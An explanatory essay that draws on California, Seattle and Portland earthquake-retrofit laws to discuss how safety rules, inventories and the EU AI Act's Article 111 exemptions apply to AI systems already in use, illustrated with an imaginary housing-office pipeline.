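# Retrofitting safety requirements onto AI systems already in use

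## Why new safety rules miss what already exists

A retrofit is a change to something already in use so that it meets a safety requirement its builders never had to meet. The word most often refers to work on old buildings in earthquake country, such as bolting brick walls to floors or adding steel frames. A retrofit mandate is a law that requires owners to strengthen, replace or remove existing structures or systems by a set date. Cities in California have passed such laws since the 1970s, and their good and bad results are on record.

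Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem. An organisation may run AI systems that it bought or built before safety rules for them existed, and a rule for new systems can leave the old ones unchanged. The earthquake laws may offer a model for covering these older systems, though this is an inference, since the laws' drafters had only buildings in mind.

### Rules for the next building

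The Long Beach earthquake of 10 March 1933 killed 115 people, most of them under falling brick. Eleven weeks later California's governor signed the Riley Act, which Turner (2004) reprints in *Seventy Years of the Riley Act*. The act required nearly every building "hereafter constructed" in the state to withstand a sideways force of at least 2 percent of its design load, or a wind pressure of 20 pounds per square foot, whichever strained the structure more. The central clause named no material, but engineers could not make brick walls without steel meet this requirement, so builders eventually stopped using them. Turner calls the result an "effective ban". Because of the word "hereafter", the ban did not apply to brick buildings already standing, about 25,000 of which were still in use in 2004.

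Codes are written this way partly for administrative reasons. From 1941 California required a permit before any construction, and officials had to examine the plans before granting one. At that stage the city can insist on corrections because the owner needs the permit, and corrections are cheap because nothing has been built. Once the building is finished, officials have no such occasion to require changes. The *Seismically Vulnerable Existing Building Fact Sheet Summary* (2024), a guide for Californian owners, states, "No building code is retroactive." Turner explains that codes let a finished building stay in use provided that the owner makes no major alterations and puts it to no riskier use than the original one.

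Waiting for old buildings to become a smaller share of the total helps somewhat. Californians have put up more than 10 million buildings since 1933, over six times the number that stood then, so the pre-1933 share has shrunk to 10 or 15 percent. But new construction doesn't make the old buildings any stronger, and newer buildings become outdated too. After 1933 builders turned from plain brick to reinforced concrete, reinforced masonry and steel, and Turner notes that some of these brought new earthquake weaknesses. Every time engineers learn something and tighten the code, buildings that met the old code become the next safety problem.

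Legislators usually write codes that are not retroactive, but they don't have to, at least under American law. In *Queenside Hills Realty Co., Inc. v. Saxl* (1946), a company had built a New York lodging house in 1940 that complied with every law then in force. Four years later, the state ordered existing lodging houses that were not fireproof to install sprinklers. When the company objected, the U.S. Supreme Court answered that "in no case does the owner of property acquire immunity" from safety regulation by having built to the rules of the day.

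In the 1980s, owners of brick buildings in Los Angeles argued that the city was taking their property without compensation by ordering them to strengthen or demolish the buildings at their own expense. Hanson (1984), in *Barenfeld v. City of Los Angeles*, wrote for the California appeal court that they were "confusing the police power with eminent domain", the power to regulate for public safety with the power to take land for public use. The court weighed the owners' possible financial loss against the public's possible loss of life and upheld the ordinance. It did not decide that the ordinance was wise, since a law of this kind survives if its reasonableness is "fairly debatable", which is a low bar.

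Lawmakers can therefore apply safety requirements to buildings already standing, but they have to do it deliberately, by writing a law with the word "existing" where the code has "hereafter". In California, that law is normally a local ordinance. CRMP's *California Residential Seismic Building Codes and Ordinances*, a page for homeowners, explains that codes govern new homes throughout the state, while a city or county can later pass an ordinance requiring updates to homes that met the code of their time. California's *Health and Safety Code section 19162* authorizes local governments to set retrofit standards for buildings they have identified as potentially hazardous to life in an earthquake.

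### Three ways a building comes down

These ordinances do not go after old buildings in general. They pick out types with a known defect, and three types matter most.

An unreinforced masonry building is a brick or block building without steel reinforcement. In the United States, the brick walls usually support wooden floors. An earthquake can pull the walls outward, away from the floors and roof, leaving the floors without support. The parapet, the low wall around the edge of the roof, can fall even in fairly light shaking, and a square foot of typical wall weighs 120 pounds or more. *Unreinforced Masonry Buildings and Earthquakes* (Reitherman and Perry, 2009) reports that in strong shaking in past US earthquakes, five out of six of these buildings dropped potentially lethal amounts of brickwork, and one-fifth of those collapsed partly or completely.

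A soft-story building has a ground floor much weaker or more flexible than the floors above, often because of open parking. Typically it is a wooden apartment block from the 1950s to the 1970s. The many walls between rooms stiffen the upper floors, but the slender posts below can carry the building's weight without offering much resistance to a sideways push. Nearly all the movement therefore occurs at ground level, until the posts lean over and the apartments fall onto the cars. Engineers distinguish "soft" (not stiff enough) from "weak" (not strong enough), though Saiyed (2025), in *Summary of Relevant Progress at the Local Level*, notes that the two usually occur together in these buildings. Under the City of Los Angeles' *Ordinance No. 183893* (2015), a ground-floor wall line counts as weak if it has less than 80 percent of the strength of the wall above, and the city may treat it as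 soft if it has less than 70 percent of the stiffness.

The third type, the non-ductile concrete building, is harder to spot from the street. These older buildings have too little steel or badly placed steel, so they break suddenly instead of bending. Well-placed steel holds a cracked column together while it sways. Without it, the column can shear through or punch up through the floor slab it supports, and the building loses the ability to carry its own weight as it moves sideways. Many of these buildings are large and stand in dense city centres. The Pyne Gould Corporation building in Christchurch, New Zealand, which collapsed in the 2011 earthquake, was a non-ductile concrete building.

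A Los Angeles task force expected the city's greatest losses to come from its soft-story buildings, which numbered about 16,000, and its non-ductile concrete buildings, which numbered about 1,400, according to KQED's *L.A.'s Resilience by Design Lays Out Ambitious Earthquake Infrastructure Plan*.

The laws came slowly. Most of the American dates here come from Filippova, Hopkins and Ingham (2025), in *Analysis of seismic risk mitigation programmes in overseas jurisdictions*, a review for the New Zealand government:

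- **1933:** the Long Beach earthquake, and the effective ban on new unreinforced masonry in California.
- **1971:** Long Beach orders owners to strengthen existing unreinforced masonry.
- **1981:** Los Angeles does the same.
- **1986:** California requires local governments in its highest-risk zone to list such buildings.
- **2013:** San Francisco passes its soft-story mandate, by Saiyed's account one of the state's earliest large programmes.
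- **2015:** Los Angeles extends its mandates to soft-story and non-ductile concrete buildings.
- **2026:** New Zealand's parliament narrows its national system for earthquake-prone buildings, as Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026) reported.

The first of these orders to strengthen old brick buildings came thirty-eight years after new ones were banned in the same city.

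### How an AI pipeline grows

A model is a program that turns inputs into predictions, text, images or actions. Its developers train it by adjusting it against many examples instead of writing out each rule. Organisations seldom use a model by itself. They run a pipeline, which is a chain of models, data sources, prompts (written instructions to a model), tools and ordinary software that together produce a result. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system in its own work. A deployer's pipeline can contain products from several providers, none of whom has seen the whole pipeline.

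In 2019, analysts at an imaginary city housing office built a model that scores how urgent each application is, using a form that clerks filled in from the applicant's papers. In 2023, the office subscribed to a language model, which produces text, to summarise long applications for its caseworkers. In 2025, it bought an agent, which uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software. The agent drafts letters to applicants and sends them. The three projects were separate, and each had a sensible purpose.

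The connections came later and with less thought, and nobody at the office ever decided that software should turn people down for housing. Filling in the scoring form was tedious, so in 2023 a clerk wrote a short script to fill it in from the new summaries. In 2025 a technician linked the agent to the score to determine what its letters would say, with a refusal as the default below a certain number. Suppose a doctor's note on page nine of an application says that the applicant cannot climb stairs, but the summary omits it. The form then shows no medical need, the scoring model computes a low score as it would have in 2019, and the agent sends a refusal.

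Nobody tested for it either. The analysts checked the scoring model in 2019 on forms that clerks had completed by hand, which has little bearing on forms that a script completes from summaries. If each of the three stages handles 97 cases in 100 correctly, and errors are independent, then about 91 cases in 100 (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97) get through all three without an error. A manager looking at any one stage sees a 3 percent error rate, while applicants face a rate of about 9 percent. If the same long, untidy files cause trouble at every stage, fewer cases are affected overall, but the errors are concentrated among the people with the most complicated lives.

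Suppose a law takes effect in 2027. Every AI system that a public body buys from then on must pass a test for omitted facts, and a person must approve any refusal. This is a good rule, but it would not apply to the housing office's system, because all three components predate it. The script and the link to the score also predate it, and a rule about purchases would not cover them anyway, because nobody bought them.

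Among the buildings, a pipeline most resembles the brick wall that pulls away from its floor, because the fatal weakness is in a joint. Pipelines are worse off in that they lack a single design. A soft-story apartment block had one, with plans that an inspector could ask to see, but the housing office has no plans of its pipeline because no one ever set out to design it.

### The parts of a retrofit mandate

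Ordinances for existing buildings typically require identifying the vulnerable buildings, evaluating them, and then planning and carrying out the strengthening, according to *California Retrofit Ordinances for Concrete Buildings* (2025), a brief from the engineering firm SGH. Making that happen takes many legal provisions, most of which appear in the soft-story half of the City of Los Angeles ordinance.

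The first part is an inventory, an official list of the buildings or AI systems that a requirement may cover. The Los Angeles building department must determine that the law covers a building before it can send the owner an order, and the owner has 60 days to appeal. A complete inventory for the housing office would have to include the clerk's script.

The law must then specify what it exempts. Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule, either permanently or until a trigger or date. A trigger is an event, such as a major alteration, that brings an existing building or system under current rules. Los Angeles sets a date and exempts purely residential buildings with three units or fewer. With AI, it is hard to decide what counts as an alteration. Linking the agent to the 2019 score changed how a low score affects an applicant without changing anything inside the scoring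 model.

A standard sets how much safety the work must provide, and it is often lower for old buildings than for new ones. Los Angeles requires retrofits to be designed for 75 percent of the design force in the national standard it cites, and owners don't have to modify the floors above the weak one. Owners have a year to submit an analysis and plans, two years to get permits, and seven to finish.

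A deployer of AI has more options than the Los Angeles owner, who can only strengthen the building or demolish it. The housing office could add a safeguard, meaning a component or restriction that prevents or limits harm, such as holding every refusal until a caseworker has read the file. It could also change, replace or withdraw a model in its pipeline.

After a retrofit, somebody has to show that the result is good enough. Los Angeles relies on a structural analysis by a licensed engineer or architect, who also signs a statement of responsibility on the plans. The AI counterpart would be a guarantee, which is a stated property of a system with evidence for it, ranging from a test result to a mathematical proof. For example, the office could state and check that no refusal goes out without a caseworker's approval, but it would struggle to support a claim that the summaries never omit anything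 important.

The ordinance makes the owner responsible for the analysis and the construction, and in some cases for relocation payments to tenants whose homes the work makes unfit to live in. An owner who keeps an unimproved building in use after the time limits expire commits a misdemeanour. When the city serves the order, it also files a certificate with the county recorder, where a buyer can find it. Selling the building does not reset the time limits.

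## Finding and listing what is in use

The Los Angeles building department had to identify the city's soft-story buildings before it could order anyone to strengthen them. Tax and housing records can show a building's age and use, but not whether its ground floor is weak. City staff therefore built the inventory in stages, starting with quick checks on many buildings and moving to slower checks on fewer. An organisation could list its AI systems in the same way, though it could learn much less about them from the outside.

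### From street view to engineer's report

According to the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's slides, *Wood Frame Soft-Story Building Retrofit Program*, staff used housing, tax and building records to list wooden buildings from before 1980, and looked at 30,000 of them on Google Maps. They ruled out 6,000, visited the other 24,000, and put 13,500 on the final list. The department's *Soft-Story Retrofit Program* page lists the features they looked for, which a person can see from outside or look up: a wooden frame of two or more stories, a design under codes older than 1978, and parking or similar open space on the ground floor.

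At this point the city only suspects that the building is weak. SEAOSC's *LA Retrofit FAQ*, a guide from the region's structural engineers, tells owners that officials "did not investigate each building in detail". An owner who gets a notice has to hire an engineer, who may find that the building is exempt or already strong enough. Under the City of San Leandro's *Ordinance No. 2024-017* (2024), owners have 18 months from the notice to file a screening and a detailed engineer's report. This approach lets a city list thousands of buildings without paying for thousands of engineering studies, but it alarms some owners whose buildings are sound.

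The City of Seattle's *Report To Policy Committee On URM List Validation* sets out a procedure for owners who dispute the city's listing of their building as unreinforced masonry (URM). The owner's engineer searches old plans, inspects the building or opens up a wall, then submits a stamped report with a fee for one hour of review ($190 in 2016). Officials can accept the report, ask for more information or refuse. If they refuse, the owner can file again with new evidence, or appeal to the department's principal engineer and then to an advisory board.

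Owners usually get a building off a Californian list by completing the required retrofit and having a registered design professional sign a letter confirming that the work follows the approved plans, as Filippova and colleagues describe. In Oakland, owners who did the mandatory minimum received a certificate of compliance, but their buildings stayed on the list of potentially hazardous buildings unless the work met a higher, voluntary standard. Tenants who found their building on Oakland's list therefore learned that some risk remained, even if the landlord had obeyed the law.

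### California's count and Seattle's

A 1979 California act allowed local governments to look for hazardous buildings, but few showed any interest. In 1984 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required them to look, saying they already had the power to do so. The Unreinforced Masonry Building Law, passed in 1986, required 365 cities and counties in the highest-risk zone to list their unreinforced masonry buildings by 1 January 1990.

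California's *Government Code Section 8875-8875.10* covers buildings that have unreinforced masonry walls and were built before local codes required earthquake-resistant design, a definition that a clerk could apply. It leaves out most warehouses, as well as buildings with five or fewer homes. For each building, officials had to record the current use and the daily number of occupants. They also had to tell the owner that it belonged to a "general type of structure that historically has exhibited little resistance to earthquake motion". Officials could say this without testing the building because it described the type. The law also gave local governments some immunity from lawsuits over what they did or failed to do in making the lists.

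By 2006 local governments had found 25,945 buildings, and owners had strengthened or demolished about 70 percent of them. Of the 365 jurisdictions, 82 reported that they had none, and six had still not finished counting sixteen years after the deadline. Those six had found only 55 buildings between them, so the number still uncounted was probably small, though nobody can be sure.

The totals were less reliable than they look. The California Seismic Safety Commission's *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (2006) records that the number of listed buildings had grown by 2.1 percent in two years, although builders had stopped putting up this type decades earlier. The commission wrote to 283 jurisdictions that year and 134 answered. It had no recent report from 98 jurisdictions that still had work to do, so it relied partly on older replies.

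No such state law covered Seattle, where officials and consultants made nine efforts to list these buildings from 1993 onwards. Some covered only a few neighbourhoods, and the one in 1994 was a training exercise for building inspectors. The first survey of the whole city, in 2009, added about 250 buildings, and a second in 2012 added another 250. In 2015 the city hired an engineer to check the list, who added 300 more and flagged 310 entries for removal. Of the flagged entries, 61 were buildings that had been demolished, 90 were duplicates, and most of the others were wood or concrete buildings with a thin layer of brick. The city finished in 2016 with 1,154 buildings by Filippova and colleagues' count, or about 1,160 by its own.

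The 2015 check shows that a single inventory entry can need several kinds of evidence. The engineer first looked for header courses, which are rows of bricks laid end-on to tie the layers of a thick wall together. A thin brick skin normally has none. If the wall was inconclusive, the next sources were the plans, the oldest permit cards, and insurance maps that marked each building's construction by colour. The City of Seattle's *Confirmed URM List* (2024) has a column for the source that confirmed each entry, such as a street photograph, a permit or a site visit. Officials still accepted that they might have missed buildings whose brickwork is not visible from public ground.

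The Washington State Department of Commerce went further in recording uncertainty. It assembled a database of 15,200 buildings and marked 1,176 as confirmed unreinforced masonry, 3,317 as suspected and 2,241 as "unknown". Recording the unknown buildings is useful because the next surveyor will know where to look.

### How a finished list goes wrong

Officials also have to keep the list up to date as owners do the work. Los Angeles failed to do this for years, as the Los Angeles Times showed in *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024). The newspaper had obtained the city's lists of soft-story and non-ductile concrete buildings in 2023 and published them as a map. Owners complained that the map showed their strengthened buildings as unstrengthened, and some had lost prospective tenants because of it.

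Reporters reviewed more than 1,000 permits and by mid-January 2024 had identified at least 56 wrong entries. The department replied that it was "confident that our retrofit data is correct". City Hall was listed as not retrofitted, although its retrofit had finished in 2001.

The main cause was a faulty join between a permit database and an address database. A building can have many permits, and the system had attached irrelevant ones to buildings on the retrofit list. The department tried to correct the number of strengthened concrete buildings, giving 73 in January, 91 in April, 127 in mid-July and 101 on 25 July. The city had stopped publishing its monthly progress reports in February. The mayor asked for a task force, automated records and an independent auditor.

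These were about 1,200 concrete buildings at fixed addresses, overseen by a department with a permit system and nine years of practice. The errors were discovered because owners could look up their own buildings and object. Officials planning an AI inventory should probably expect a higher error rate and would be wise to let outsiders search it.

### The federal list of AI uses

The US government has the largest AI inventory among those considered here. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement. The memo covers existing AI as well as new AI.

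The latest combined US federal inventory came out in April 2026 and covers 2025. *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that it has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies. Only 1,818 of those entries describe AI that an agency has deployed or is piloting, so much of the list consists of plans and retired projects. Each entry is a "use case", meaning a purpose for which an agency uses AI. Several entries can involve the same model, and a pipeline can appear as one entry, as several, or not at all.

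The growth in this list is not a reliable measure of growth in AI. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105 percent, from 1,757 entries in 2024, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a rise of nearly 70 percent, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects. Some agencies omit the identification numbers needed to track an entry from year to year. The Justice Department has said that its inventory is incomplete, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

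The memo's safety requirements apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including decisions about access to public housing. An official who disagrees about a particular use has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found from agencies' 2025 plans that they identify high-impact uses in different ways. The Labor Department has an assessment form, the Energy Department's working group wrote a checklist, and the Transportation Department consults a review committee.

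Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, about 12 percent of the total. They ruled out another 110 that the memo presumes to be high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, nine of them law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The inventory entries for over 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information about safeguards. The inventory was published the same month that agencies had to comply or stop using the AI.

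The "principal basis" test works badly for pipelines. Under a footnote in the memo, AI inside a decision pipeline may fall outside the definition if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The imaginary housing office from the previous section could argue that none of its three components meets the definition, because the summary only helps to fill in a form, the score only ranks the applicant, and the agent only writes the letter. Each argument is defensible on its own, even though the components together result in people being refused housing.

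Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover the housing office, but it would also cover many harmless tools, and agencies that cannot document 445 uses would struggle with several times that number. The broader test still seems better for an inventory, because each entry can be short. Officials can apply the narrower test later to decide which entries need expensive work, much as Los Angeles looked at 30,000 buildings to find 13,500.

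Other governments tie disclosure more closely to individual decisions. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) describes a Canadian register from 2025 and an older Canadian duty to score the risks of automated decisions about citizens. A 2016 French law requires officials to tell people when they have used automation in a decision about them. Such notices could expose gaps in an inventory, since people who receive one can check whether the system is listed.

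### Why AI is harder to list than brick

California defines a hazardous building by a material and a date. There is no equally simple test for AI, and officials at the US Interior Department reported that the various meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion" among staff. Vought's memo excludes software that follows only rules written by people. Taken alone, the clerk's script at the housing office would be excluded, because it only copies facts from a summary into a form. But the memo also covers functions that rely on AI, and everything the script copies comes from a language model, so two careful officials could disagree about whether to list it.

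AI also comes built into other products. The memo's definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. Some agencies now publish a separate list of these, and for a small agency that list may be the whole inventory. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reported no covered uses beyond features of commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot and Teams, for tasks like summarising meetings and sorting email. A supplier can add such a feature in a routine update. The customer gets a new AI system without buying anything, so a search of purchase records will not find it.

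Staff can also bring in AI on their own. A caseworker with a backlog might paste an application into a chatbot on her own phone and copy the answer into the file. The office has no contract for the chatbot, and its network may hold no trace of it. Asking staff is the most direct way to find out, but they will not answer candidly if they expect punishment. An amnesty would protect staff who report what they use, roughly as the 1986 law's immunity protected local governments.

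The companies that sell the housing office its summaries and its agent may both rent the same language model from another company. If so, a kind of document that causes errors in the first stage may also cause them in the last, and the office would not know why. Federal entries seldom help identify shared models. Brookings found that most give no details of how the system was developed. Of the roughly 1,600 that do, about 63 percent involved contractors.

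### Component lists

One remedy for hidden dependencies is an AI bill of materials, a structured list of what an AI system contains. It can include models and their versions, datasets, software libraries and outside services. The idea comes from ordinary software, where security teams use such lists to find every program that contains a faulty component. If a provider announced that one version of a language model drops medical details from long documents, a deployer with good component lists could search for that version to find the affected pipelines.

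Suppliers limit how detailed the list can be. A provider may treat its training data or its own suppliers as trade secrets, and it may change a hosted model without changing the name. A list of parts also can't show how often the summaries omit something important, so that has to be tested.

For a pipeline that grew by accident, the larger problem is that the danger may lie in a connection between components. When the housing office's technician linked the agent to the score, he added no model, dataset or supplier, so a bill of materials would look the same before and after the change unless the office had also recorded the settings and what feeds into what. An inventory of pipelines needs to include these connections as well as the components.

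### An entry for the housing office

The entry below records how each fact was confirmed, a practice taken from Seattle's list. It also covers several items that Vought's memo requires federal agencies to address when they assess high-impact AI, such as its purpose, its data and the name of whoever accepts the risk. The memo would not bind a city office, but these items are reasonable to borrow.

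| Field | What the office can write | How it knows | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks housing applications and writes to applicants | Project papers from 2019, 2023 and 2025 | Any decision that software should refuse people |
| Person responsible | A manager for each of the three projects | Staff records | Anyone responsible for the whole pipeline |
| Components | Scoring model, summarising service, clerk's script, agent | Analysts' files, two contracts, an interview with the clerk | The language models behind the two purchased products, and their versions |
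| Connections | Summary to script to form to score to agent to letter | The technician's account | The reason for the refusal threshold |
| Data | Applicants' papers and completed forms | Case files | What the providers used to train their models |
| People affected | Everyone who applies | Application records | How many got a refusal that no caseworker had checked |
| Tests | Scoring model, on forms completed by hand | The analysts' 2019 results | Any test of the summaries or of the whole pipeline |
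| Impact | High, because it affects access to housing | The presumption in the federal memo | – |
| Risk accepted by | Nobody | No signature on file | A name |

The office could fill some of the gaps itself. A caseworker could pull a hundred refusals, read the original papers and count how many applicants had a medical need on page nine that was missing from the form. Only the providers can say which models they use, and the office's contracts may not require them to tell it. The office may never learn the reason for the threshold if the technician picked a round number and has forgotten why.

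The entry is still useful even with visible gaps. Seattle worked for years from a list full of duplicates and demolished buildings, and the engineer who corrected it in 2015 started from that list. A regulator could learn from the housing office's incomplete entry that the pipeline exists, what it does to applicants, and which managers to send an order to.

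## Exemptions for older systems, and what ends them

Los Angeles sends every owner on its list an earthquake-safety order with deadlines, regardless of the owner's plans for the building. Seattle and Portland, Oregon, require earthquake work only when an owner applies to alter a building or change its use. Without one of these triggers, the owner doesn't have to do the work. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, treats many older AI systems the same way.

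### Triggers in Seattle and Portland

A draft of Seattle's code for existing buildings lets people go on using a building that was lawful under an earlier code, "provided such occupancy is not unsafe". The main exception is for buildings that undergo a substantial alteration. Filippova and colleagues list four kinds: repairs to a building with a damage ratio of 60 percent or more, large additions or renovations that extend a building's useful life, a change to a more hazardous use, and the reoccupation of a building that had been mostly vacant for over two years. An owner who made a substantial alteration had to commission a report on the building's seismic weaknesses and bring the building up to a reduced version of the current earthquake standard.

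Seattle narrowed this trigger in September 2025. According to the City of Seattle's *Substantial Alteration Legislation* (2025), vacancy alone no longer counts, nor does a change of use in less than 20 percent of a building, and spaces of 7,000 square feet or less are exempt. The Seattle City Council's *Council President Nelson celebrates passage of permitting bills to help small businesses* says the old rule had prevented many small businesses from opening. It also reports that the city had issued about 180 substantial alteration permits in eight years, or 22 to 23 a year. Seattle has more than 1,100 unreinforced masonry buildings, so at that rate, reaching them all would have taken about fifty years even if every permit had gone to a different one.

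Portland's city code sets more exact thresholds. The owner of an unreinforced masonry building must strengthen the whole building when alterations or repairs within two years cost more than $40 per square foot, or $30 if it has two or more stories. The city has adjusted these amounts for construction costs since 2004. The owner must also strengthen the whole building when it changes to a more hazardous use, if the change covers more than a third of the floor area or adds 150 or more people. An owner who replaces more than half the roof covering must only brace the parapets and anchor the walls to the roof.

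Portland adds up all changes of use since 1 October 2004, so an owner can't avoid the one-third limit by converting a quarter of the building now and another quarter in five years.

The triggers did not work well. By 2014, as Filippova and colleagues report, owners of Portland's roughly 1,850 unreinforced masonry buildings had fully upgraded 89, partly upgraded 129 and demolished 109, less than 20 percent of the total after about two decades. A city committee later estimated that some 85 percent of the remaining buildings had had no retrofit. The Portland Bureau of Emergency Management's *Unreinforced Masonry (URM) Building Policy Committee Report* (2017) points to the basic flaw, which is that buildings that stay in the same use without major upgrades "will never be required to be retrofitted". Triggers mostly affect owners who are already spending money on their buildings, and miss neglected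 buildings.

In California cities that ordered owners to act, 87 percent of listed brick buildings were strengthened or demolished, compared with 13 to 25 percent in cities where programmes were voluntary or only notified owners. Cities that chose mandates may also have had wealthier owners or more determined councils, so the mandates probably don't explain the whole gap.

Portland's committee recommended a mandate, but owners of small buildings lobbied against it and the plan is on hold. The city has since loosened its trigger. The City of Portland's *BOD 26-02* (2026), in effect since 4 May 2026, lets a building add up to 149 people or 10 percent of its lawful occupancy, whichever is greater, before a retrofit becomes compulsory. A building with a lawful occupancy of 4,000 can now add 400 people. The city reasoned that strengthening a large building can cost far too much relative to 150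 extra occupants. Shopkeepers in Seattle made a similar complaint. There is steady pressure to raise the threshold because a trigger puts the whole cost of fixing an old defect on one modest project.

### What the EU requires of older AI

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, or in regulated products, such as lifts. Article 111 sets out how the Act applies to AI that was already on the market or in use. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote the article's second paragraph and added a fourth. The first and third paragraphs are unchanged and appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

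| Paragraph | What it covers | On the market or in use before | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI components of large EU databases, such as those for visas and asylum | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| 2, first sentence | Other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Only after "significant changes in their designs" |
| 2, second sentence | High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities | The same dates | By 2 August 2030 "in any case" |
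| 3 | General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| 4 | Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Marking of output by 2 December 2026 |

The Act's outright bans, including a new one on certain image generators, apply to systems of any age. Four of the five exemptions in the table end on a fixed date, as in the Los Angeles ordinance. The fifth, for high-risk systems in private hands, depends on a trigger alone.

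The cut-off for that group used to be 2 August 2026. The amended paragraph ties it to the start of the high-risk rules, which lawmakers postponed in the same regulation. Providers therefore gained sixteen more months to release systems for listed uses under the exemption, and two more years for AI in regulated products.

Since 2 December 2026, providers of older generative systems have had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish news report from that day, lists text, images, audio and video among the content they must mark. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers had given providers four months to adapt "without disrupting the market".

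Some providers prepared early. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude. It is too soon to know how many others met the deadline. Four months is much shorter than the seven years Los Angeles gives owners of soft-story buildings, probably because a company running its model on its own servers can change the output for every customer at once, whereas each apartment block needs its own builders.

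### One unit exempts the next

According to Recital 39 of the 2026 regulation, the exemption for private high-risk systems also covers later units of a system if the provider lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before the cut-off. (A recital is an introductory paragraph in an EU law that guides interpretation without imposing duties of its own.) The provider can go on selling the system without further certification "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

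If, on 1 December 2027, a company sells one copy of a program that ranks job applicants, it can sell ten thousand more over the next decade without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't change the design. A competitor with a program that is no worse has to meet all of those rules if it makes its first sale two days later.

Under recital 39, the stock of exempt AI can grow, because new copies of an exempt system are also exempt. California's Riley Act of 1933 didn't allow this for buildings. A builder who had finished a brick block in 1932 couldn't keep putting up copies from the same plans, so the state's stock of old brick buildings could only shrink.

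### Is the exemption a loophole?

One objection to the exemption is that it has no end date and rewards companies for leaving a design unchanged. A provider that finds a fault in an exempt system has to weigh the benefit of fixing it against the risk that the fix counts as a significant change, which would make every high-risk requirement apply at once. Providers also have an incentive to rush a first unit onto the market before the cut-off, which is still a year away for the listed uses.

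Both American cities avoid penalising safety work in this way. Portland excludes the cost of seismic improvements from the total it compares with its threshold. In Seattle, a voluntary seismic improvement does not by itself count as a substantial alteration, according to a City of Seattle document on its retrofit rules. Article 111 contains no such exclusion. Lawmakers could add one for changes that only reduce risk, but they would need a way to check that a change qualifies, since almost any update can be described as a safety improvement.

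The case for the exemption rests on legal certainty and cost. Recital 177 of the original 2024 Act justifies it as a way to give operators time to adapt and to avoid disrupting the market. Recital 39 adds a clear rule for products sold in many copies. Without it, two identical lifts could have a different legal status because one left the factory a week later. The European Parliament and Council also acknowledge that technical standards for high-risk systems are late and that applying the requirements without them could raise costs significantly.

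These are good reasons to give providers more time, but they don't justify an exemption without an end. A fixed date also provides certainty, and the same article sets one for public authorities, general-purpose models and the EU's own databases. Seattle offers building owners certainty in return for making their buildings safer, whereas the EU gives it to providers who have left their systems as they were. If owners strengthen their buildings now, Seattle assures them that the work will satisfy a future mandate, "absent a public safety necessity". The City of Seattle (2025) reported only nine applications in roughly the first year.

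AI systems may also be harder to leave unchanged than brick buildings. The average unreinforced masonry building in Portland was 88 years old in 2017, and many had served the same purpose for decades. Customers expect software to improve, and few companies could sell an unrevised hiring program for ten years. The trigger in Article 111 may therefore apply to a larger share of older systems than Portland's did to older buildings, if someone notices the changes.

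Portland's rules apply only when a building owner applies for a permit, which is when an official looks at the plans. Nobody needs a permit to edit a prompt or install a new version of a model. The provider initially decides whether its own change was significant, and it has a financial reason to decide that it wasn't.

Lawmakers could set an end date for the remaining systems. The American rulings on New York's lodging houses and Los Angeles's brick buildings upheld costly duties on owners who had obeyed the law when they built. Those rulings don't bind the EU, but Article 111 already imposes deadlines on several kinds of older system. American courts don't accept every such duty. Portland ordered owners of unstrengthened brick buildings to display warning placards and notify their tenants, then repealed the ordinance in 2019 after owners sued and a federal judge ruled it illegal.

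### Which changes count

Neither Article 111 nor recital 39 defines a significant change, but recital 177 treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act does define. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements) and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

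The definition is awkward to apply to exempt systems. They have never had a conformity assessment, so no change to them can have been planned in one. They also never had to comply, so it is unclear how a change could affect their compliance. The most workable test is probably whether the change alters how the system performs on matters the requirements address, such as accuracy and human oversight. Regulators have no numerical threshold comparable to Portland's one-third of the floor area.

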